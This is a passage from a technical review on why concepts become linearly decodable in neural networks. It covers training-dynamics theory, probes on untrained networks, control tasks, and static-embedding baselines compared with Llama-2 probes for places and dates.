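| 10,000 | 139 | 29 | 0.65 |

Parallelism rises past its final value after about one unit of time, peaks near 1, and then takes hundreds of times as long to fall back to it.

### Why parallelism can peak and then fall

At the start, the interaction grows at only 5% of the signal's rate (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05), so the signal dominates the hidden states almost at once. When the output layer can predict the shape part of the targets well, little error is left there, and the pressure to strengthen the signal weakens. The error in the interaction part is still nearly untouched, so the interaction keeps growing. In the equation, the effective noise ratio of the targets climbs from 0.1 to 2. Its product with the inputs' noise ratio of 0.5 is then 1, and parallelism begins to fall.

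The fall in parallelism depends on the noise ratio of the targets. If the ratio is zero, as it is when the targets are separate labels for shape and colour, parallelism goes to 1 and stays there. Yang and colleagues point out that the ratio can be considerable in next-token prediction, where each target is one draw from a distribution.

The scale of the starting weights affects the height of the peak but not the final value. With the same data and starting strengths of 1 and 0.5, the peak is 0.76 instead of 0.99. With 10 and 5, it is 0.64, barely above the final 0.63. Yang and colleagues prove that as the starting weights shrink, the peak approaches 1 and the time spent near it grows without limit. A training run could therefore stop while parallelism is still close to 1, even though it would eventually fall much lower. So we could not conclude from nearly parallel directions at the last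 checkpoint that the data have no interactions.

Some evidence from outside the linear model supports this. Yang and colleagues trained small image networks to predict the shape and colour of objects in rendered scenes, with an interaction added to the targets. In one convolutional network, parallelism moved up and down during training and levelled off well below 1. In a second set of networks, with 20 random seeds per setting, peak parallelism was lower when the starting weights were larger, as the theory predicts.

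We don't know of an equivalent test on a language model's checkpoints. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It reports that probe scores in two Pythia models usually rise throughout training, while the loss's sensitivity to a concept's directions can peak and fall. Sensitivity and parallelism are different quantities, so this finding does not confirm the predicted peak in parallelism, but it does suggest that a probe score can keep rising while other quantities rise and then fall.

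### How much of the final value is inherited

The equations don't support splitting the example's final parallelism of 0.63 into 0.33 inherited and 0.30 learned. If the input noise ratio were 1 instead of 0.5, the raw inputs would have a parallelism of 0, but training would still end at 0.52, not at 0.30.

The final value is also the same for any starting strengths above zero. A network whose first layer began with a parallelism of 0 or 0.9 would still end at 0.63 on these data. The input geometry matters because it affects how fast each mode grows throughout training, not because the first hidden states survive. In this model, an untrained baseline measures what is present at step 0 but poorly estimates how much the inputs contribute to the result.

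In a language model, parallelism before training depends on the words chosen for the test. At step 0, the differences keys − key and lamps − lamp are nearly perpendicular because the embeddings are random. But if we measure grammatical number with "keys" and "key" in two sentence frames, the same two random vectors appear in both, so parallelism can already be high. A checkpoint study of learned parallelism should use different nouns in each context.

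### Deeper and non-linear networks

If a network has several hidden layers and all layers amplify a given mode equally, the final parallelism increases from layer to layer. With the noise ratios in the example, a network with six hidden layers would end with parallelism of 0.43 in the first, 0.60 in the third and 0.78 in the last. The small image networks showed the same trend across eight layers.

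In the theory, the logarithm of the noise ratio also varies linearly with depth at every moment of training, from its value for the inputs to its value for the last hidden layer. All layers therefore change together, by amounts proportional to their depth. This fits only the weaker form of our earlier prediction, that directions should appear in the last layer no later than elsewhere. The middle layers gain parallelism at the same time as the last one because an improvement to any layer passes through to the output.

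Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide networks, two common non-linear steps, ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) and a smooth S-shaped function, cannot increase positive parallelism and usually reduce it. In Gemma 4, removing the non-linearity from the last block raised the average cosine from 0.21 to 0.24. Yang and colleagues also find that parallelism depends more on the inputs and less on the targets in ReLU networks than in linear ones. With perfectly clean targets, a linear network always ends with a parallelism of 1, but a ReLU network does so only if the noise ratio of the inputs is at most 1. If transformers behave similarly, the structure of the inputs could matter more than the linear formula suggests.

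### Which concepts come first

The shape–colour model follows one concept at a time. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, study the order in which a model learns many concepts. They begin with a table that has a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise, and they subtract each column's average from its entries. A singular value decomposition then breaks the table into a sum of patterns, which they call concepts. Each pattern gives every word and every context a positive or negative score, and its singular value measures how much of the table it accounts for.

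Suppose there are two animal words and two plant words. Four contexts allow either animal word, four allow either plant word, and each word also has one context to itself. The pattern that separates animals from plants then has a singular value of 3. The pattern that separates the two animals from each other has a singular value of 1, as does the pattern that separates the two plants.

The learner stores a free vector for every word and every context, as in the model of Jiang and colleagues, and fits the table by squared error. If the vectors start very small and aligned with the patterns, each pattern stays near zero at first, then rises sharply to full strength after a delay inversely proportional to its singular value. With starting weights of about 0.0003, the animal–plant distinction reaches half its final strength at time 2.8 and the finer distinctions at time 8. Random starting weights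 of the same overall size gave similar curves in simulations.

In Zhao and Thrampoulidis's simulations with cross-entropy, the patterns emerged in the same order, but their strengths kept growing instead of levelling off, because a softmax never reaches a probability of exactly zero. They did not prove this result, which is difficult to do because the patterns affect one another under cross-entropy. For a special choice of starting weights, *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (2025) derives an equation in which the growth of each singular value depends on all the others.

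The theory predicts that models learn broad distinctions before fine ones, and a two-layer transformer trained on template sentences about organisms followed this order. It separated animals from plants by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the data) and learned finer classes, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. The order depends on the data. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis reweighted the examples in a simpler classification task so that all singular values were equal, the model learned every pattern at the same time.

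We are cautious about using this theory to predict when Pythia learns grammatical number or gender. A single pattern rarely matches a concept people would name. In a small dataset of children's stories, Zhao and Thrampoulidis had to combine the first two patterns to pick out verbs, and needed a third to separate past from present tense. The table also ignores frequency, so a single ungrammatical "is" after a plural subject counts as much as a thousand uses of "are" in the same context. Finally, the analysis assumes that hidden states have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, but Pythia's have far fewer. In a small test with too few dimensions, the model learned only the patterns with the largest singular values.

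*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski and Bahri, 2025) reports that analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman" already appear in the strongest patterns of word co-occurrence, then improve and level off as weaker patterns are added. If training adds patterns from strongest to weakest, parallelism should rise early and then plateau, without the later fall that the shape–colour model allows.

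### Squared error and the role of the softmax

Jiang and colleagues derive parallel directions from gradient descent on the softmax loss. Yang and colleagues derive them from squared error, without softmax or probabilities. Rising parallelism across a model's checkpoints therefore fits the softmax explanation but does not show that the softmax loss is responsible, since training with squared error could also produce it. The log-odds equation still guarantees linear decodability at the last layer of a model that predicts well.

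Both accounts rely on a linear output layer, which was also what mattered when Saurez and colleagues replaced the unembedding with a non-linear network. Both also need the right structure in the data. For the targets to produce a shared shape direction, different contexts with the same shape must have some next words in common. Suppose instead that each of the four shape–colour classes is followed by its own word, equally often. The targets then have a noise ratio of 1 and a parallelism of 0, so they provide no reason for a shared shape direction under squared error. The same is true under cross-entropy. Zhao and Thrampoulidis note that when every context has exactly one next word and all words are equally common, every pattern has the same singular value and no broader concept stands out.

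Researchers could isolate the effect of the softmax by training the same transformer on the same text, once with squared error and once with cross-entropy, and comparing the parallelism curves. Zhao and Thrampoulidis compared the two losses in their simplified model, but they tracked singular values rather than parallelism. We expect some differences, since squared error fits probabilities and cross-entropy fits log-odds. The ratio between the probabilities of "king" and "queen" can be the same in two contexts while the difference between them is a hundred times larger in one context than in the other.

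### An output layer that is always at its optimum

The exact solution of Yang and colleagues also assumes that the output layer is always the best possible one for the current hidden states, which in effect means it learns much faster than the rest of the network. In a real model, both start from random or zero weights and learn together.

Yang and colleagues tested the assumption by training small linear networks both normally and with an optimal output layer, using 12 random seeds. Loss fell more slowly in normal training because the output layer started at zero and first had to learn a useful map. The parallelism curves also differed early on, when the version with the optimal output layer peaked. Later, the two versions had similar loss and parallelism. Yang and colleagues conclude that the assumption is a useful approximation for later training but does not describe the earliest steps.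 The theory predicts the fastest growth in those steps, so we put more weight on the formula for the final value than on the early part of the curve.

Researchers can test the assumption in a language model that has public checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they can freeze the hidden states, fit a new unembedding to them, and compare its loss on held-out text with that of the model's own unembedding. If the assumption holds, the two losses should be nearly equal. The lag that He and colleagues found between Pythia's hidden states and its unembedding suggests that the losses differ early in training, at least for subject number.

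## The case that an untrained network already makes concepts decodable

The theories of training start from random vectors, in which no concept has a shared direction. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found, using untrained BERT models, that a probe can still score well on such vectors. If a probe does almost as well at step 0 as at the last checkpoint, its final score may come more from the input, the architecture and how the probe was fitted than from training.

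### How a probe memorizes random vectors

An untrained model gives each token a fixed random vector, and these vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. In 512 dimensions, a token's vector has a cosine of only about 0.18 with the closest of 50,000 others. Each vector therefore identifies its token, and a probe can use it to look up anything that depends on the token alone, such as whether "keys" is plural.

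A weighted sum can serve as the lookup table. Its weight vector w can be the sum of the vectors of the plural nouns in the training data minus the sum of those of the singular nouns, with every vector scaled to length 1. The dot product of w with the vector for "keys" is then 1, from the copy of "keys" in w, plus noise from the other nouns. With N nouns in d dimensions, the noise is typically about √(N/d). In 512 dimensions, this crude probe labels 99% of the nouns correctly if there are 100, 84% if there are 500 and 63% if there are 5,000.

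Logistic regression does better because it can adjust the weights to cancel the noise. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many labels a linear classifier can fit. Take N points with no special alignment, which random vectors satisfy, and label each one 0 or 1. Of the 2^N possible labellings, a probe with d weights and a bias can reproduce this many without error:

2 · Σ C(N − 1, k), summed over k from 0 to d

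Here C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1. For a 512-dimensional hidden state, the formula gives these shares.

| Word types | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 513 or fewer | 100% |
| 900 | 99.999% |
| 1,000 | 79% |
| 1,026 | 50% |
| 1,100 | 1.3% |
| 1,200 | less than 0.0001% |

A linear probe can fit almost any labels for up to about two word types per adjustable weight. In the largest Pythia models, which have 5,120 dimensions, that is about 10,000 word types. Nearly all possible labellings are arbitrary, so a perfect fit is not evidence that the vectors encode grammatical number.

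Ordinary held-out data do not reveal this memorization, because most words in the test sentences also appeared in the training sentences, with the same vectors and usually the same labels. Above the limit, accuracy falls gradually. A probe can also fail on rare words and still have high overall accuracy, because a few common words make up much of any text.

The same probe should fail on words it has never seen, because their random vectors are independent of the probe's training data and of grammatical number. Unseen plural and singular nouns are equally likely to fall above the probe's threshold, so with balanced classes the expected accuracy is 50%, however many words the probe has memorized. Apart from shared endings, the main exception is a neighbouring word, such as "these", that indicates the noun's number.

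### What random layers add

Attention carries information about neighbouring words to the probe, even in an untrained transformer. Random queries and keys produce scores near zero, so attention is close to uniform. In "The keys to the cabinet", the first layer multiplies the vectors at all five positions by the same random matrix and adds roughly the average of the results to the vector at "cabinet". The matrix turns the vector for "keys" into another fixed vector, which identifies the word just as well. Its signal is weaker because it makes up only a fifth of the average, so the probe needs more examples to find it.

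The non-linear parts of each layer then produce random combinations of these ingredients, such as a value that is large only when two particular words occur together. A linear probe on these combinations can fit functions that a linear probe on the raw input cannot.

*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) measured how much the random layers contribute. It trained small transformers to read the digits of a number n and write the digits of n/2 if n is even or 3n + 1 if n is odd. For a base-8 model, it fitted linear classifiers to the raw digits, an untrained encoder and the trained encoder.

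| Representation | Remainder of n divided by 16 | Leading digit of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input digits | 100% | 60.7% |
| Untrained encoder | 100% | 85.2% |
| Encoder at step 2,000 | 100% | 93.9% |
| Encoder at step 160,000 | 100% | 99.5% |

The remainder depends only on the last two digits, so any representation that preserves the digits and their positions gives a perfect score. The leading digit of the output can depend on several input digits. For this property, the random layers raised accuracy by 24 points over the raw digits, more than the 14 points that training added. Gomezjurado Gonzalez also found that remainders were decodable well above chance from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with random weights.

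### The untrained LSTMs of 2018

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares trained LSTMs with LSTMs that kept their random starting weights. Zhang and Bowman fitted classifiers to the hidden states using about 50,000 sentences of newspaper text. The classifiers predicted either a word's part of speech, from 45 tags, or its CCG supertag, from 1,327 tags that specify how a word combines with the words around it. They had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, so they could memorize more than a linear probe can.

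The lexical floor in the table comes from assigning each word its most frequent tag.

| Task | Share of labelled data | Lexical floor | Untrained LSTM | Language model, 63 million sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags | 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
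| Supertags | 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM was only 3 points behind the language model on part of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. With 1% of the data, it was more than 20 points behind on both tasks and below the lexical floor. We would expect this if the classifier trained on the untrained LSTM was memorizing words, because it would need examples of each word. A classifier that uses a general feature needs far fewer examples.

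Classifiers on random embeddings reached 90.2% on part of speech and 71.6% on supertags, almost exactly the lexical floor, so they had learned a lookup table from words to tags. Adding one untrained LSTM layer raised these scores to 93.8% and 85.4%. Since that layer had learned nothing about English, the gain must have come from the neighbouring words it mixed into each hidden state. The gain was larger for supertags, which depend more on context.

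Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The classifiers did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. Training seems to discard some information about neighbouring words, so the trained models' better tagging scores did not come from having more word identities for a classifier to memorize.

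### Which training objectives improve on random weights

The same experiments compared four objectives, using one kind of LSTM and one source of text. A language model predicted the next word, with one LSTM reading forwards and another backwards. A translation model turned English into German, a skip-thought model predicted an adjacent sentence, and an autoencoder reproduced its input. The table gives the best layer's score with all the labelled data.

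| Training objective | Training sentences | Part of speech | Supertags |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.8% | 85.4% |
| Autoencoding | 63 million | 91.8% | 83.2% |
| Skip-thought | 63 million | 95.6% | 90.3% |
| Translation | 5 million | 96.0% | 92.2% |
| Language modelling | 1 million | 96.4% | 92.5% |
| Language modelling | 63 million | 96.9% | 93.1% |

The autoencoder learned to copy its input almost perfectly, yet syntax was less decodable from its hidden states than from those of an untrained network. Whether training makes syntax more decodable therefore depends on what the model has to predict. Language models did best, even when trained on a fraction of the other models' data.

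This gives some support to the view that next-token prediction creates the structure. All four models produce words through a softmax, but only the language model applies it directly to the probed network's output, at every word. The other three apply it to the output of a separate decoder. Zhang and Bowman likewise suggest that a loss at every token could explain the language model's advantage, and add that tagging also requires one label per word, which may favour that model.

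A forward-only language model like Pythia scored 95.3% on part of speech but 84.9% on supertags, slightly below the untrained network's supertag score. The comparison is unfair because the untrained network had access to the words on both sides of each word. An untrained baseline is informative only if it receives the same input as the trained model.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure memorization directly. For each word type they drew a random tag from the overall distribution of the 45 part-of-speech tags, and they gave every occurrence of the word that tag. "Keys" might become a determiner and "cabinet" a past-tense verb, whatever the sentence. No language model has learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The highest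 possible score is the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest. Selectivity is then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a language model made of bidirectional LSTMs. On its first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. This is a good argument for linear probes, although their 71.2% accuracy on arbitrary labels shows that they also memorize a great deal. Limiting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 lowered its control score to 64.0% and its real-task score by only 0.2 points. Dropout, the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably make the non-linear probes more selective.

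*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best solver memorizes each word's tag and ignores context.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the control score comes from the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its real score, even though the paper's other tests indicated that it was the most selective probe. The objection seems right to us, because a probe can recognize words only if the hidden states preserve them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states. Memorized labels take more bits than labels that follow a simple rule.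 The paper reports that probes evaluated this way do not need tuning to become selective.

### Why the two controls remove different things

An untrained baseline applies the same probe to the same text and architecture, but with untrained weights. Its score includes any accuracy the probe gains from memorizing words, from information about neighbouring words that the random layers mix in, and from clues in the tokenizer. A control task instead uses the trained model with labels unrelated to the language, so its score reflects how easily the probe can recognize words in that model's hidden states.

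A probe can therefore pass a random-label test but fail a comparison with an untrained network. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, applied both controls to SynFlowNet, a network that reads molecules as graphs of atoms and bonds and designs drug molecules by choosing chemical reactions. They fitted linear probes for eleven chemical properties to its vectors for 32,054 molecules. When they shuffled the labels, the probes fell to chance, so memorization did not explain the scores. But probes on an untrained network with the same architecture scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every property. For drug-likeness, the probe explained 58.6% of the variance with the trained network and 58.1% with the untrained one.

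Chemistry software can calculate all these properties from the molecular graph, and random layers evidently preserve enough of the graph for a linear probe to recover much of the same information. Only the trained network can generate good molecules, so training taught it something that these probes don't detect. A S and colleagues used a single random initialization, but another seed is unlikely to make gaps this small important.

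A probe that decodes grammatical number from learned static embeddings can pass both controls. It can be selective and beat an untrained baseline on unseen words, even though no layer has processed the context.

### When subtracting the baseline misleads

Subtracting an untrained network's score from a trained network's can give a wrong estimate of what was learned, as results from Hewitt and Liang show. They compared the two layers of ELMo with an untrained LSTM, using linear probes for part of speech. We calculated the control scores from the accuracies and selectivities they report.

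| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The second layer scores only 0.3 points higher than the untrained network on part of speech, but training seems to have replaced one source of information with another. Words are harder to recognize in that layer than in the untrained network, by about 10 points on the control task, so the probe must have relied on something other than word identity to reach nearly the same accuracy. Subtracting the untrained score therefore seems to underestimate what the layer learned about part of speech, because it assumes that training only adds to what the probe could already use.

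This untrained LSTM received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so part of its 96.3% came from training. A fully random network would probably score lower.

A ceiling distorts the difference too. In the LSTM experiments of Zhang and Bowman, going from 93.8% to 96.9% on part of speech is a gain of 3.1 points, but it removes half of the remaining errors. One remedy is to report the share of the available improvement:

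share = (trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) also uses a normalized score that accounts for a random baseline. The baseline has random layers but trained token embeddings. The probe of the pre-trained model also trains the embeddings, so the two differ only in whether the layers' weights are random or pre-trained.

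Even after normalizing, the share attributed to training depends on how much labelled data the probe has. For part of speech, the same two networks give a share of 50% with all the data and 80% with 1% of it. A fair report would give both scores and state how much data the probe had.

### Arithmetic at initialization

Arithmetic is a useful test case because researchers can write down the quantities a model might compute on the way to its answer. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained 10-layer transformers to find the digit in position D of a number N in base B. For N = 255 in base 16, the digit in position D = 1 is 15. The standard method raises B to the power D, divides N by the result, rounds down and takes the remainder after dividing by B. The trained models were right 99.8% of the time on new combinations of N and B.

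Linear probes on the trained models explained all the variance in B^D and 96% of the variance in the quotient N/B^D. Probes on untrained copies recovered much of the same information, in some cases nearly as well. Training closed 98% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one for B^D, 89% for the final answer, and at most 33% for the quotients (confidence interval 15% to 55%).

A linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D explained only 25% of the variance in B^D and 50% in the quotients. This does not prove that the random layers performed arithmetic, because the network receives each digit as a separate vector. A probe can therefore assign any value to any digit, while the regression has only one weight for each of the three numbers.

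Darade and Thorat then tested whether the trained model used the quotients at the position where they were most decodable. They replaced what the output positions read from that position with the corresponding values from another prompt. When the prompts differed only in the digit position D, the model almost always gave the other prompt's answer. When they differed only in N or B, its answer never changed. The quotients depend on all three numbers, so the output positions were not using quotients read from there.

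Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, give a clearer example of memorization. They froze the random layers of a small transformer and trained only the unembedding, which amounts to fitting a linear probe. On addition modulo 199, the model reached 47.9% accuracy on the training pairs and 0.4% on new pairs, where guessing gives 0.5%. When they also trained the input embeddings, accuracy on new pairs rose to 100%.

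Random layers can therefore carry out a real computation, but only on inputs that training has adapted to them. In a checkpoint study, a concept may then become decodable in the middle layers because the embeddings have changed, while the layers are still close to their initial weights.

The amount of labelled data matters here, as it did for the LSTMs. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze an encoder and trained a new decoder on 1,000 numbers, accuracy on new numbers was 96% with a trained encoder and 27% with a random one. With 50,000 numbers, both accuracies exceeded 99%.

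### Interpretable features without training

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts without choosing them in advance. It learns a large set of features and represents each hidden state as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then ask a language model to describe each feature from example texts, and score the description by how well it predicts where the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using trained weights, random weights and the step-0 checkpoints.

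In many settings the trained and random models received similar scores, and the gap was narrower in larger models. Scores fell close to chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. A consistent vector for each token, even a random one, seems to be enough to produce many features that a language model can describe.

The random and trained models did differ on one measure, the range of tokens a feature responded to. In the random models, a typical feature responded to one token or very few at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because "active on the word *keys*" is as easy to describe and check as an abstract concept.

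*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead randomized part of the autoencoder and used a trained language model. The interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. This weakens the case for the metric but is not evidence about untrained language models.

Other methods show a wide gap between trained and random networks. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) looked for 175 concepts, such as animals and emotions, using only the sign of each dimension of the hidden state. A dimension counts towards a concept if its sign separates the concept's tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. They detected all 175 concepts in trained Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 168 of 171 in trained Mistral 7B. With random weights, they detected none in Qwen or Gemma and 11 of 175 in Mistral.

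The method probably shows such a clear gap because it has little capacity to memorize. It scores one dimension at a time and fits no weights. A random dimension will rarely have the same sign for dozens of unrelated tokens, whereas a linear probe can combine thousands of dimensions to separate them. The control used one random seed per model, but the gap is too large for the choice of seed to matter much.

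### What this view predicts for checkpoints

If untrained structure and memorization explain most of a probe's success, the probe's score should be high at step 0 and change little as the network trains. This pattern should be strongest for properties of common words and for probes trained on plenty of labelled data. Saphra and Lopez's nearly flat curves fit the pattern, but they don't include a score at step 0.

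For the same language model, the apparent onset of a concept should also depend on how much labelled data the probe is trained on. Suppose a study defines onset as the first checkpoint with at least 90% of the final score. In Zhang and Bowman's part-of-speech results, the untrained network reaches 97% of the trained model's score with all the labelled data, which puts the onset at step 0. With 1% of the data, the untrained network reaches only 79%, so the onset would come later.

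Word identity should become harder to decode during training. The untrained LSTMs were better than the trained ones at recalling neighbouring words, and an untrained LSTM had higher control accuracy than either layer of ELMo. Control accuracy could therefore fall across checkpoints while accuracy on the real task stays flat, which would make selectivity rise. These comparisons cover only the start and end of training, so they don't show when the fall occurs.

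At step 0, the score on unseen words should be at chance if the tokens share no endings and the context gives no clues. The same applies to word categories in the untrained unembedding, because its rows are random vectors. Any later rise on such a test must come from training, so it is better evidence of learning than a rise on familiar words.

Small differences from a step-0 checkpoint could be due to its random seed, which researchers can check for the smaller models with PolyPythias. Training also changes the overall size of the weights. Heap and colleagues found that random models with weights rescaled to match the trained ones often resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did. A step-0 baseline may therefore understate what a random network can do.

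This view leaves much unexplained. An untrained model cannot choose between "are" and "is", even when a probe can read the subject's number from its hidden states. Random embeddings also cannot explain parallel concept directions. Much of the recent evidence concerns molecules or digits, where the probed properties are exact functions of the input, so these results may not apply to more abstract properties of text.

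Word order should be particularly hard to decode from an untrained transformer. "The keys near the lamp by the cabinet" and "The lamp near the keys by the cabinet" contain the same words and both end in "cabinet", so near-uniform attention in the first layer gives almost the same hidden state at that word. Later layers can pick up only a faint trace of the order. A trained model has to distinguish the two to predict the verb. If a probe for the subject's number separates such pairs at a later checkpoint but not at step 0, neither memorized nouns nor random mixing can explain the improvement.

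## The case that word statistics alone account for the decoding

An untrained network places "Lyon" no closer to "Marseille" than to "Osaka", because their vectors are random. In ordinary text, Lyon and Marseille share many neighbouring words, such as "French" and "Paris". Any method that gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours will put them close together, and a linear probe may then be able to recover the cities' locations from their vectors. According to the third explanation of linear decodability, which builds on this fact, the decoded structure is real and comes from training, but fixed word vectors already contain it before any layer has processed the context.

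### Probes for places and dates

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) is the main test case. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for representations of space and time inside language models. Their largest dataset has 39,585 places around the world with latitude and longitude, and another has 37,539 historical figures with the year of death. They ran each name through a model, stored the hidden state at its last token, and fitted a linear probe to these states using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variance in the true values that it explains on unseen names. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and one that does worse than guessing the average scores below 0.

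In Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, linear probes reached an R² of 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for years of death. Non-linear probes did little better. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence that the models learn more than superficial statistics.

Gurnee and Tegmark also saw a weakness in the argument. Suppose a model has a separate feature for each country but no notion of where countries lie. A probe can multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the results, which puts every place at the centre of its country. The map would then be in the probe's weights, not in the model. To test for this, they held out one country at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction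 was, so chance is 0.5. Holding out countries raised the error in Llama-2-7B from 0.071 to 0.170. The probes put held-out countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong position, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence for a learned map. We add that a held-out country still has neighbours in the training data. Places in Portugal share many associations with places in Spain, so a probe could locate them roughly without a general map.

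### The same probes on static embeddings

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran four published analyses, on place, time, pain and emotion, with static embeddings instead of hidden states. The place and time analyses used the same names, train-test split and type of probe as Gurnee and Tegmark. Barenholtz represented each name as the average of its words' 300-dimensional vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec or fastText. The average ignores word order, and no network processed the name.

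These averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and year of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Barenholtz then extracted hidden states from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B and scored all predictions on the same test names. In the table, "order" is the correlation between predicted and true values after subtracting the average of each country or century. A probe that picks up only the country or century scores 0.

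| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Order within countries | R², year of death | Order within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B, selected layer | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, selected layer | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| True country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | – | 1.00 | – |

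The last row shows a predictor that is given the correct country or century and predicts that group's average. It beats every model because nearly all the variance is between groups. A higher R² on these data therefore mostly reflects better sorting into countries and centuries. Barenholtz argues that word associations supply this kind of information, since places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions. A real map should also order places within a country, but the language models gain much less there.

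We think the within-country figures understate what Llama-2 contains. The probe minimizes total error, almost all of which lies between countries, so fitting the order inside them improves its score very little. Barenholtz also removed from the hidden states everything that a linear function of the country could predict, and fitted a new probe to the rest. The figures for order within countries then rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz further removed what the static word vectors could predict beyond the country. Llama-2's hidden states thus contain a good deal of geographic detail within countries that the usual probe misses and that averaged static vectors do not explain. For dates, the figure for order within centuries was only 0.13 after the first removal and 0.03 after the second.

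### Layer 0

Gurnee and Tegmark began probing after the first layer, so their curves do not show how much information was present before any processing. Barenholtz added layer 0, the token embeddings. These were read at the last token, which may be only a fragment of the name because Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names into several tokens. Even so, Pythia's layer 0 reached an R² of 0.50 for latitude and 0.57 for longitude, about the same as GloVe. For year of death it reached only 0.34.

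Averaging the embeddings of all tokens in a name raised these scores to 0.52, 0.60 and 0.52, and Llama-2's scores were almost identical. The embedding matrix of a trained model therefore contains about as much information about places and dates as GloVe does. The later layers add about 0.2 in Pythia and 0.3 in Llama-2, and combining a name's tokens does not explain this gain.

Some of the static and layer-0 scores may come from the probe memorizing individual words. About a quarter of the place names include a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and a probe can learn where Iowa is from any vector that identifies the word, even a random one. A run with one random vector per word would measure how well a probe can score from word identity alone and show how much the learned associations add.

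### Vectors for entities

The word "Washington" has a single static vector, whether it refers to the state, the capital or the president. To avoid this ambiguity, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a vector for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles it is linked with. These vectors are still static, but each represents one place or person. They cover 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the next table includes only those places and figures.

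| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entity vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates and come close to Llama-2's on year of death. But Pythia's median error on places is less than half that of the entity vectors. R² depends heavily on the largest errors, so Pythia probably locates most places much more accurately than the entity vectors do, and a minority very badly.

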